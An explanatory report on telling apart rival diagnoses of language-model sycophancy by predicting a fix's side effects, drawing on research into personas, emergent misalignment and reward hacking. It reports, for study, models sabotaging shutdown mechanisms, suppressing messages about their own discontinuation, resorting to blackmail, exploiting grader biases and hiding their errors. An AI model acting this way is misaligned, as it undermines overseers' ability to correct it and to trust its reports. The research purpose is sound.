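# Predicting the side effects of a language-model fix from rival diagnoses

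## What it means to predict the side effects of a fix

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a model misbehaves, such as by flattering its users, its developers look for a cause and change something. The change often works, but it much less often shows that they found the right cause, because the same change can fix a problem that has any of several causes. Predicting side effects is a way to tell these causes apart. Before changing anything, the investigators write down, for each plausible explanation, which other behaviors should change along with the misbehavior and which should not. Then they make the change, run a wide set of tests, and see which explanation's predictions were correct.

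The target behavior is the misbehavior that developers want to remove from a model, and the fix is whatever they change to remove it. A diagnosis is a proposed explanation for the target behavior. A side effect, or spillover, is any change the fix causes in behaviors it was not aimed at. This report uses spillover as evidence for judging between rival diagnoses, although developers usually treat it as a nuisance.

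### Where a behavior comes from, and where a fix can act

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Pretraining teaches the model to predict what many kinds of people would write. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this gives it the ability to play different characters. Post-training then teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful "AI Assistant" that users meet.

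Post-training usually has two parts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning, or RL, follows. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the result, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes model behavior to "many small incentives" of this kind. After training, a developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation.

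A fix can act at any of these points. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is the quickest, but it affects only conversations that include it, because it doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training with different data or a different reward does change the parameters. Researchers can also look for a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading and writing) that is associated with a trait, and shift the activations along or against that direction. The bluntest fix is to go back to an earlier version of the model.

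A fix can act at a different stage from the one that caused the problem. For example, an instruction not to flatter can suppress flattery that the model learned from the reward, and new training examples can mask a habit it learned in pretraining.

Fixes that change a model's parameters tend to affect other behaviors too, because every behavior depends on the same parameters. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to broad bad behavior. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) mentions a stranger case, in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds took on a nineteenth-century manner on questions unrelated to birds.

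In a toy example, a model's output is a weighted sum of three features, and a fix must raise the output by 1 on an input with features (1, 1, 0). Ordinary training makes the smallest change in the weights that achieves this, adding 0.5 to each of the first two weights. As an unintended side effect, the output also rises by 0.5 on an input with features (0, 1, 1), while it does not change on (0, 0, 1).

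Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output over some set of other inputs, and show that, up to a constant, it is at least

$$\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $r_0$ is the gap between the model's current outputs and those the fix requires, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest sensitivity of the fine-tuned outputs to a change in the parameters. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond when the parameters move in the directions the fix uses. If $\gamma$ is well above zero, the fix spills over to those outputs, however little the parameters move. In their experiments, the distance between inputs did not predict spillover, so the fix may still change a behavior that looks unrelated to it.

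The proof covers a squared-error objective and a handful of fine-tuning examples, and its bound weakens as the number of examples grows. The experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, much smaller than a chatbot. The result is still a good reason to expect side effects in language models, but predicting which ones will occur in a particular case requires a diagnosis.

### Why success leaves the cause open

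Suppose a model praises whatever its users show it, and in tests it calls weak poems and hopeless business plans excellent 60% of the time. One group of investigators thinks the reward used in training favored agreement. This is plausible, since OpenAI found that user ratings can favor agreeable responses. Another group thinks the model has taken on an agreeable persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy. On this diagnosis, flattery is only the most visible of the model's agreeable tendencies.

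The two diagnoses are not quite rivals yet, because a reward for agreement might have produced the agreeable character. For them to compete, the first group must also claim that the reward taught a habit that appears only in the situations the reward covered, where a user offers an opinion or a piece of work and hopes to hear that it is good.

The developers now fine-tune the model on 2,000 conversations in which the assistant appraises users' work honestly. If the flattery is a confined habit, these examples train it away where it occurs, and if it comes from the model's character, they change the character. According to the persona selection model, a theory by Marks and colleagues that *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes, fine-tuning moves a model toward whichever persona best explains the training examples, and a flatterer would not write 2,000 frank appraisals. Both groups therefore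 expect flattery to fall, and it falls to 20%. If each group gave that outcome a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a result is under one diagnosis than under the other) is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. The fix has improved the model, but the result does not favor either diagnosis.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. They chose training strings on which two rules gave the same answers: "as many opening as closing parentheses", and the stricter "every parenthesis properly nested". Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. The models split into one cluster for each rule,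 plus a small third cluster that went by the first symbol alone, a shortcut these models never used on familiar strings. Accuracy on the familiar strings could not have revealed these differences. These were tiny models trained from scratch on an artificial task, not repaired models, but the same reasoning applies to a fix for flattery. Rival diagnoses can all fit a drop in flattery on the kind of conversation the fix used, yet predict different behavior on other kinds.

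One such place is the model's readiness to admit its own errors. Suppose the testers let the model finish a task with a mistake in it. The user has not noticed, says thank you, and asks whether the work is ready to send. Before the fix the model owns up 40% of the time. An agreeable character keeps quiet for the same reason that it praises bad poems, to avoid spoiling the mood, so a fix that replaces the character should bring more admissions. A confined habit of praising users' work has no bearing on the matter, and the rate should stay about where it was. The two groups might write:

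| Behavior | "The reward favored agreement" | "The model took on an agreeable character" |
|---|---|---|
| Praises weak work (the target) | Falls by 30 points or more (90%) | Falls by 30 points or more (90%) |
| Admits an error the user has not noticed | Stays within 5 points (75%) | Rises by 10 points or more (70%) |
| Confesses to an error when its work was correct | Stays within 5 points (90%) | Stays within 5 points (90%) |

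The numbers are made up, but the result in the second row would settle the argument. If admissions climb to 58%, the first group will be tempted to reply that users surely gave poor ratings to confessions too, so the reward also explains the rise. That may be true, but it is a different diagnosis from the one in the table and should have had its own column.

The character diagnosis shouldn't be favored in advance either. In *Story Imprinting*, some of the behaviors that pass from training stories to a model are arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and it is hard to think of a coherent persona that would explain them.

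### The steps of the method

1. Write the diagnoses, each definite enough to be wrong.
2. Derive what each one predicts and enter it in a prediction table, with behaviors as rows, diagnoses as columns, and the expected direction, size and probability of change in each cell. A claim that a named behavior will stay within a stated margin is a no-change prediction, and it counts as much as the others.
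3. Choose the fix. Some fixes would have much the same side effects under every diagnosis, and these are useless for the purpose however well they cure the misbehavior.
4. Freeze the tests. The test battery is the fixed set of behavioral tests that will run before and after the fix, and nobody adds to it or drops from it once the results are in.
5. Measure the model on the whole battery, before and after.
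6. Score each diagnosis against the results. The prize is a signature: a pattern of changes and non-changes that one diagnosis predicts and its rivals make unlikely.

The second and third steps overlap in practice because each prediction is about a particular fix. In the example, the system prompt instruction "do not praise weak work" might have left the admission of errors unchanged under both diagnoses, in which case the second row of the table would not have helped distinguish them.

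Each of these steps has precedents, but no one appears to have published an investigation of a language model in which researchers wrote down side-effect predictions for every rival diagnosis before applying the fix.

### Older forms of the idea

Statisticians faced a harder version of this problem because they often could not run experiments. *Statistical science* recounts a 1965 paper on such studies that William Cochran read to the Royal Statistical Society. Cochran recalled that "about 20 years ago," in the fuller passage reproduced by *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024), someone had asked R. A. Fisher how to get from association to causation without an experiment. Fisher replied, "Make your theories elaborate." The answer puzzled Cochran at first, since the usual advice is to keep theories simple. Fisher meant that one should work out as many different consequences of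 a causal hypothesis as possible and check whether each holds.

Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, adds the condition that matters most here, which is that researchers must make their predictions before seeing the data, because an elaborate theory built afterwards to fit an unexpected pattern has no value. In Small's example, a study of whether playing football in high school harms mental functioning decades later, the protocol predicted that former players would do worse than similar men who had not played. It also predicted that they would do worse than each of two comparison groups, one made up of men who had played sports without collisions. Finally, it predicted no difference before the age of 35, since the acute effects of a concussion clear up within three months in most patients. This no-change prediction is useful because, if the players had already lagged in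 their twenties, the likelier explanation would be that they had differed from the other boys all along.

Developers can still learn from people who cannot run experiments, even though they can experiment on a model as often as the budget allows. Testing a fix shows only that it reduced the flattery, which nobody doubts. Why the model flattered in the first place is a question about the past, and on that question the developer is not much better off than Cochran was.

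Psychologists and evaluators of social programs developed a similar practice called pattern matching. Trochim (1985), in *Pattern Matching, Validity, and Conceptualization in Program Evaluation*, describes it as matching an expected pattern to an observed one, and gives much of the credit to earlier writings by the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. The standard example, from Trochim's *Other Quasi-Experimental Designs*, is an algebra course. Evaluators rank ten measures by how much the course should affect each, with algebra most affected, geometry somewhat and creativity least. They then take the measures before and after the course. If the gains follow the predicted order, only another cause that would have produced the same order could explain them instead.

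Trochim accepts ten effects that are each too small to reach statistical significance, provided they line up as predicted. This has some merit, because if all orders were equally likely, a perfect match on ten measures would occur by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. But the behaviors of a single model change together, so a general drift toward blunter answers could put ten of them in the predicted order even if the favored diagnosis were wrong. A complicated pattern is also harder to match, even when the theory behind it is sound. Trochim concedes in *Pattern Matching for Construct Validity* that a match supports every other theory that would have predicted the same pattern, so the method here requires a column of predictions from each rival diagnosis as well as the favored one.

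Epidemiology supplied the most exact tool of the three. *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense* repeats an example about bicycle helmets. If helmets protect people, those who wear them should have fewer head injuries but about as many injuries to the rest of the body. If helmet wearers are just more careful, they should have fewer injuries of every kind. Injuries to the rest of the body are a negative control outcome, meaning an outcome that the treatment should not affect. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who routinely run a version of an experiment that should show no effect.

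In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate the two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not cause it, and it must be open to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest. They also ask researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result. People often forget the second condition, shared bias. A test of arithmetic would be a poor control for the flattery fix because, although the fix should not affect arithmetic, neither would most of the things that might distort the count of admitted errors.

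The third row of the table does better. The new training may have made the model generally self-critical, or the program that grades the transcripts may count any blunt sentence as an admission. Either would raise the number of confessions to errors the model never made, which neither diagnosis predicts will change. If those false confessions rise by 15 points while true ones rise by 18, the second row no longer gives much support to the agreeable character.

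A control that doesn't change is weaker reassurance than it seems. *Negative controls* warns that a result near zero can come from two biases in opposite directions, which could happen in many ways with a fine-tuned model. For example, the model might criticize itself more readily, while the grader misses some of its confessions because its style has become curter. The measured false-confession rate could then stay the same.

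## Writing rival diagnoses and deriving what each predicts

"The model is sycophantic" renames the flattery without diagnosing its cause, so nobody could use it to predict whether training the model on frank appraisals would also make it admit more of its errors.

A diagnosis supports predictions once its supporters have specified what in the model produces the behavior, in which contexts that cause acts, and which other behaviors depend on it. The cause might be a habit, a character, or a link between a phrase and a response. The expected side effects follow mostly from the dependent behaviors, because a fix that changes the cause should also change them.

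Researchers have made the most progress on the question about contexts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counts an explanation as good if it helps people predict how the model will behave on related prompts. An automated pipeline called CHIVE runs a model on many prompts, picks out surprising responses, and edits the prompts to test which edits make the behavior appear or disappear. It produces thousands of explanations from real user conversations. By design, these explanations describe only behavior, not the model's internal computation or training data. Two diagnoses can therefore agree on every prompt that brings out flattery and still disagree about what else a fix will change.

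*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of rival diagnoses. Suppose that after a change in training, a model interferes much less often with attempts to shut it down. It may have become less inclined to preserve itself, or less inclined to meddle with any process that humans have set in motion, including shutdown. Both explanations fit the observation, but they predict different behavior when the threat doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. One of the paper's test environments could distinguish them. In it, an AI assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the AI. The new model should suppress this message less often than the old one if the training reduced self-preservation, but about as often if the training only taught it to leave running procedures alone.

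For a more direct test, the researchers suggest comparing cases where interference would change the outcome with cases where it would not. They tried this, along with eleven other changes to the environment, in 628,653 samples from 23 models. Whether the interference would work made little difference to the models' behavior, which the researchers take as some evidence that concern for consequences does not strongly drive it. They add that their version of this change was often subtle, and that they do not know what the models believed about it.

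Their results also show that a general theory can predict some effects much better than others. They wrote down the expected direction of each effect beforehand. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, raised misbehavior as expected in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. Predictions about human oversight rested on equally plausible arguments but held much less consistently.

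### A reward favored the behavior

According to the reward diagnosis, the scoring in training favored flattering answers over frank ones. Researchers can check this before changing the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers training where the reward comes from a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. It derives a single statistic of those choices that determines whether the learned reward favors agreement, and so whether further training will amplify it. If the reward doesn't favor agreement, the diagnosis is wrong.

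However, training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so a favorable reward is not enough to produce a behavior. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave graders several kinds of bias. Models learned to exploit biases toward certain words and self-praise on both datasets, but they did not exploit a bias toward a certain tone on one dataset or toward a certain format on the other. The researchers suspect that the favored tone and format were too rare for the model to discover their advantage in the time it had.

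A trained model's bias can also be much weaker than the reward model's preference that produced it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a particular kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. The reward model's bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the model trained on it had a bias of only about 0.08 and 0.12, roughly a fifth as much. Investigators who measure a strong reward for flattery should therefore not expect the trained model to flatter equally strongly. If it flatters much more than the reward can account for, something else probably contributed.

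How far a rewarded habit spreads depends on what the rewarded conversations had in common. In the flattery example, the user always offered a piece of work or an opinion. Under this diagnosis, the model learned to approve what the user offers, so fine-tuning it on frank appraisals of work should also make it agree less with mistaken opinions, though the effect may be smaller. The fine-tuning should not affect how readily the model admits errors, because in those cases the user has offered nothing to approve.

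This assumes that the model learned the feature an investigator would pick, which is not always so. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models learned on math problems that choosing option A was rewarded. Several then chose A more often on a general-knowledge exam that was not part of the training, so the habit had carried over with the multiple-choice format. Switching to unbiased training afterwards helped some of the models but did not reliably remove the habit. The original reward may therefore have caused a behavior even if correcting the reward does not cure it.

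### Training strengthened a broad persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the persona diagnosis its most definite form. The characters that a model learned in pretraining serve as hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example works as evidence. If the Assistant answers the input $x$ with the output $y$, training gives more weight to the characters who would have answered that way:

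$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

One can predict spillover by asking what sort of character would give the trained answer and what else that character would do. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than other people to be malicious, which on this theory is why training on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment. The theory would also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of U.S. states as 38, since people who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century.

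A toy calculation for the flattery fix shows how this can produce side effects. Suppose the Assistant starts out as an agreeable character with probability 75%, a candid one with 20% and a harsh one with 5%. An agreeable character would write a given frank appraisal with probability 0.1, and the other two with 0.6. After two such examples, the agreeable character falls to 8%, the candid one rises to 74%, and the harsh one rises to 18%. The harsh character gains too because it was as likely as the candid one to write the examples. The persona diagnosis therefore predicts more admitted errors, and also more rudeness unless the appraisals are kind as well as frank. Real fine-tuning is not literally this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strict view of fine-tuning as an update on evidence is somewhat too strong for the findings so far.

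The theory makes one prediction that is hard to derive from the outputs alone. When researchers train on the same insecure code but have the user ask for it, writing the code no longer suggests malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned, as the theory predicts. Researchers could change the flattery fix in a similar way by having each user demand a brutal review. The appraisals would then be evidence of obedience more than of candor, and admissions of error should rise less.

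This diagnosis is risky because investigators can find a character to fit almost any pattern after the fact. The theory leaves room for this because it doesn't require the Assistant to be one coherent character in every context, the model to always stay in character, or the persona to explain all of an assistant's behavior. Investigators who blame an "agreeable character" should therefore list its traits before applying the fix, including some that a person who had only seen the flattery would not expect.

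### Ordinary learning as a rival to the persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behavior can spread after narrow training without a change in the model's character. Fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts that resemble the training data, and this resemblance can be measured in advance.

Researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, recommendations of extreme sports and insecure code, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then tested each model on 822 prompts from real conversations that could plausibly draw harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the model's internal activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between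 distance and harmfulness, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

They also rewrote datasets in another format without changing the content, turning bad medical advice into code, for example, and insecure code into advice. Whichever format the data started in, the code version produced less misalignment than the advice version, by 52.5% on average. We would expect this if misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, since the test questions were worded like requests for advice. If training instead gave the model a malicious character, it is less clear why that character would show less when the same bad advice was written as a Python function.

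Their most direct evidence against the persona diagnosis comes from comparing fine-tuned models with models that a system prompt had told to act evil. Across four models, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the evil prompt. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. The experiment counts against a complete switch to one evil persona, which is a stronger claim than Marks and colleagues make. In Marks and colleagues' theory, the Assistant is still a distribution over characters, and the context of each conversation affects which one appears.

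There are other reasons for caution. Li and colleagues reported results from each model's best-performing layer, although the pattern held across many layers. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so some of the effect may come from how much freedom a prompt leaves. Distance did not predict what happened when they added random text to the end of a prompt, and they fine-tuned only on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. Awasthi and colleagues had found that distance between inputs did not predict spillover, but the two results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues measured distance inside the model.

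Other experiments give some support to both diagnoses. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics, and its views shifted to match on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. A political character would explain that well. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, however, ideological shifts shrank as questions moved farther from the training topics.

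Testers can distinguish the two accounts of the flattery fix by asking about an uncorrected mistake both in a discussion of a poem, which is close to the training data, and in a bookkeeping task, which is far from it. The model should admit the mistake more often in both if the fix replaced an agreeable character, but mostly in the poem discussion if ordinary learning spread from the training examples. The table below has no column for distance from the training data because distance doesn't explain why the model flattered. It is better used as a baseline for every column, since a diagnosis explains little if its predictions match those based on distance alone.

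### A cue became tied to a response

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 may answer that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5 + 8 = 13. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model is combining two ideas of the Assistant, one who expects trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that some feature of the question triggers a habit of contradiction. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, and each has accidental patterns that a model can learn along with the intended lesson.

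Researchers traced such habits in the language model Tülu 3 to its training data, all of which its developers have published. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a question merely uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. Another dataset contained about 250 questions about inventions that had a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Training on them taught the model to reject such questions, but it then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

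Murray and colleagues tested whether the invention questions caused models to reject true facts, rather than merely correlating with it, by training models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the rejection of true facts, and so did adding examples in which the model accepted true facts. In every case the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. This is a successful no-change result, since the fix reduced the unwanted response and left the wanted one in place.

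Here the side effect spreads through a link between a cue and a response, and the cue can appear in any subject. In one of Tülu 3's math datasets, the questions often contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the answers often used a Python tool that the model does not have when deployed. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary math questions without changing their meaning, use of the tool rose by 50% and accuracy fell. Later reinforcement learning on math problems did not remove the habit.

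Suppose the model learned to flatter from a tutoring dataset in which beginners introduced their work with "I've been working on this" and got praise. The cue diagnosis predicts that the phrase will bring out praise even in a practical question, such as how to sort a spreadsheet by date. If the 2,000 frank appraisals contain the phrase, they should weaken this response too. How often the model agrees with mistaken opinions or admits errors should not change. The diagnosis also predicts that the model flatters much less when the user leaves out the phrase, which can be checked before the fix.

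### Safety training left a gap

Post-training covers a limited range of situations, and in others a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. On this diagnosis, the model learned the misbehavior in pretraining, and post-training did not remove it.

Marks and colleagues describe several cases that fit. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 did not write a poem but continued the text as though the request were part of a data file. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a common motive of dangerous AIs in writing about AI takeover. It seems unlikely that any reward in post-training encouraged that.

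However, post-training can also affect text well outside its examples. In another experiment, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The researchers let the model continue the user's message, though post-training does not teach it to write user messages. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained version gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

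Comparing the model with its pretrained version is also the best early check for a gap in post-training. If the model flatters poets because post-training never covered appraisals, the pretrained version should flatter them too when prompted to act as an assistant. If the pretrained version is much franker, the model must have learned to flatter in a later stage of training.

How far the fix's effects spread depends on which cases the earlier training missed. Suppose the honesty examples covered questions of fact but not opinions about users' work. When asked for such an opinion, the model would draw on how people on the web respond to a beginner's first poem, and many of those people mention their own early efforts. The model's praise should then come with claims of a human past, such as a remark about "my own first novel," and training on frank appraisals in an assistant's voice should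 reduce both. This fix would not fill other gaps, such as a lack of training on admitting mistakes.

### The model misread the task

Sometimes a model follows its instructions as it understands them, and the instructions are at fault. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be confused or scheming against its developers, and the two cases need very different fixes.

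*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports over 100,000 trials across thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a setting of this kind that Palisade Research had introduced. A model works through math problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. In 1,000 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the next problem at once only 7% of the time. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned it of the shutdown and told it to comply, and to 100% when they also made clear that the shutdown took precedence over the math.

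This last result fits the diagnosis of misreading, but a reader objected in the comments that it also fits another. The model may recognize that staying on would help it finish, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, the instruction suppresses one bad act but leaves the reasoning that led to it, and would not stop the model from, for example, reporting its user to the government. Full compliance after a clear instruction is likely under both diagnoses, so that result has a likelihood ratio near 1.

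Another variant told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made it resist more, but compliance stayed at 100%. This is better evidence, although the researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival, and the model often treated the setting as a puzzle or a trick in its reasoning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives related cases, including a finding that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail.

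One diagnosis of flattery is that the model interprets "What do you think of my poem?" as a request for encouragement. Fine-tuning would change that interpretation, and hardly anything else depends on it, so flattery should fall and other behavior should stay the same. Even before the fine-tuning, the model should have been frank with users who asked whether a poem was good enough to submit. This is easy to test, but a frank answer would not rule out the rival diagnosis that the model has an agreeable character, because such a character might also obey a clear request for frankness.

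### Two behaviors can move together without a common origin

The derivations so far assume that two behaviors that change together have the same cause. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail.

Researchers invented characters with two unrelated traits. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents about each character, in styles such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction, and trained models to predict this text mixed with ordinary web pages. This barely changed the models' own behavior. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one trait, such as the rubber-duck style. The other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to suitable questions, depending on the character and the model.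 The same fine-tuning never produced the second trait in models that had not been trained on the documents.

Perhaps any further training would have brought out the hidden trait. To check, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on similar behaviors that the documents did not describe, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. The hidden trait then appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the trait from the documents.

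A model can also chain links together. One set of documents connected the duck style to discouraging friendships, and another connected discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. No single document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, but fine-tuning on the duck style alone made the model recommend whisky 64% of the time. For the other two characters, the model showed the last behavior in the chain 71% and 100% of the time.

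The documents were artificial and their instructions explicitly linked the traits, so the results are evidence of what is possible, not of how common such links are in real training data. The experiment also strengthened a behavior, whereas a fix removes one. But something similar could happen with the flattering model. Pretraining text may contain many descriptions of assistants who flatter and conceal their mistakes, and of others who are frank and admit them. If so, fine-tuning the model on frank appraisals would also bring out admissions of error, even if the reward had taught it only to flatter, because pretraining had already linked the two kinds of frankness.

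A rise in admissions would thus show only that frankness and admitting errors are now linked in the model, not that an agreeable character caused the flattery. Developers can look for such a link in advance by prompting. Hahm and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for one trait, without any fine-tuning, brought out the other in 45% to 56% of responses from models that had seen the documents and in none from models that had not. Developers who still have a version of the model from before the suspect reward can ask it for frank appraisals and check whether it also admits more errors. If it does, the link is older than the reward, and supporters of the reward diagnosis should give a rise in admissions a higher probability than they otherwise would.

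### Filling in the table

The table gives each family's prediction for the same fix, the 2,000 frank appraisals. The numbers are invented. "Stays" means a change of at most 5 percentage points, and the figure in brackets is the probability that supporters of the diagnosis give to that outcome.

| Behavior, with its rate before the fix | The reward favored agreement | The model took on an agreeable character | "I've been working on this" became tied to praise | Post-training never covered appraisals | The model misread requests for an opinion | Do all columns agree? |
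|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises weak work, the target (60%) | Falls by 30 or more (90%) | Falls by 30 or more (90%) | Falls by 30 or more (90%) | Falls by 30 or more (90%) | Falls by 30 or more (90%) | **Yes: cannot discriminate** |
| Agrees with a mistaken opinion (50%) | Falls by 10 or more (65%) | Falls by 10 or more (80%) | Stays (85%) | Stays (75%) | Stays (80%) | No |
| Praises the user in a practical question that contains the phrase (30%) | Stays (60%) | Falls by 10 or more (65%) | Falls by 10 or more (80%) | Stays (80%) | Stays (75%) | No |
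| Admits an error the user has not noticed (40%) | Stays (75%) | Rises by 10 or more (70%) | Stays (85%) | Stays (70%) | Stays (80%) | No |
| Claims a human past in its feedback (20%) | Stays (85%) | Stays (60%) | Stays (85%) | Falls by 10 or more (65%) | Stays (85%) | No |
| Confesses to an error when its work was correct (10%) | Stays (90%) | Stays (90%) | Stays (90%) | Stays (90%) | Stays (90%) | **Yes: cannot discriminate** |

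The two rows marked "Yes" can't favor any diagnosis over another. Both tests are still worth running, the first to show whether the fix worked and the second as a negative control. A row for general knowledge or arithmetic couldn't distinguish the diagnoses either. Graham and colleagues found that their political training left general capabilities intact, and none of the five diagnoses gives a reason to expect otherwise here.

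No two columns are the same across the other four rows. The agreeable-character diagnosis predicts the most changes, so it runs the greatest risk of being wrong. The misreading diagnosis predicts a change only in the target, so it will match the results of any fix whose effects happen to be narrow. A perfect score would therefore be weaker evidence for misreading than for the agreeable character. An instruction that clarifies the request would test the misreading diagnosis better than fine-tuning does.

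Some cells are less confident because the diagnosis doesn't clearly imply a result. An agreeable character might mention a human past to bond with a user, so supporters of that diagnosis give only 60% to no change there. A reward for approving users' work might extend to a spreadsheet, since that is also a piece of work. Writing 60% is better than claiming a more precise prediction than the diagnosis supports, but it also means that the result can count only a little for or against the diagnosis.

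Each diagnosis needs a probability for every outcome in a cell, not only the most likely one. If supporters of the reward diagnosis give 75% to "stays" for admitted errors, they must also divide the remaining 25% among the other outcomes. Suppose they put 10% on a rise of 10 points or more, while supporters of the agreeable-character diagnosis put 70% on it. If admissions then climb from 40% to 58%, that result is 7 times as probable under the agreeable character as under the reward (0.70 / 0.10). If a test of an earlier version of the model has shown a link between frankness and admitting errors, the reward's supporters might put 25% on the rise instead. The ratio would then drop to 2.8, and the same result would be much weaker evidence for the agreeable character.

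Starting rates also matter, because a behavior that occurs 4% of the time cannot fall by 10 points. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend expressing changes as odds ratios, since a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger change than one from 50% to 54%. The first multiplies the odds by more than five, while the second raises them by less than a fifth. Investigators whose rows start at very different rates are better off writing their predictions as odds ratios or setting a separate margin for each row.

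A single sycophancy score for each model would not distinguish the five diagnoses above, because they would all predict a fall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also provides evidence against relying on one score. In its benchmark, which measures eight separate behaviors after emergent misalignment, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed, and a low overall rate could conceal a large shift in one of them.

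### Mixed causes and the diagnosis nobody listed

The columns treat the causes as alternatives, but several may have contributed. For example, Murray and colleagues removed an entire dataset that taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. This lowered the general rate at which the model rejected true facts, in addition to any effect of the 250 invention questions. Both a narrow cue and a broader tendency had contributed to the rejections.

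If investigators take seriously the possibility that two causes both contributed, that mixture needs its own column, with its own predicted sizes. Believing in a mixture is different from being unsure which cause is right. If investigators give equal odds to the reward and the agreeable character, they should expect admitted errors either to barely change or to rise by 10 points or more, with little chance of anything between. If they think instead that each cause produced half of the flattery, the most likely result may be a rise of 7 points. That is too large for the reward column and too small for the character column, so both diagnoses would appear to have failed.

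A fix can also fail because a trait has several causes. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the training examples that displayed a trait and trained the model again. This had little effect on most of the traits, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and a tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. The filter may have missed the relevant examples, or other sources may have been enough to sustain the traits. So if the flattery persists after the developers remove the tutoring dataset, they have shown that the dataset was not its only source, but the dataset may still have taught it.

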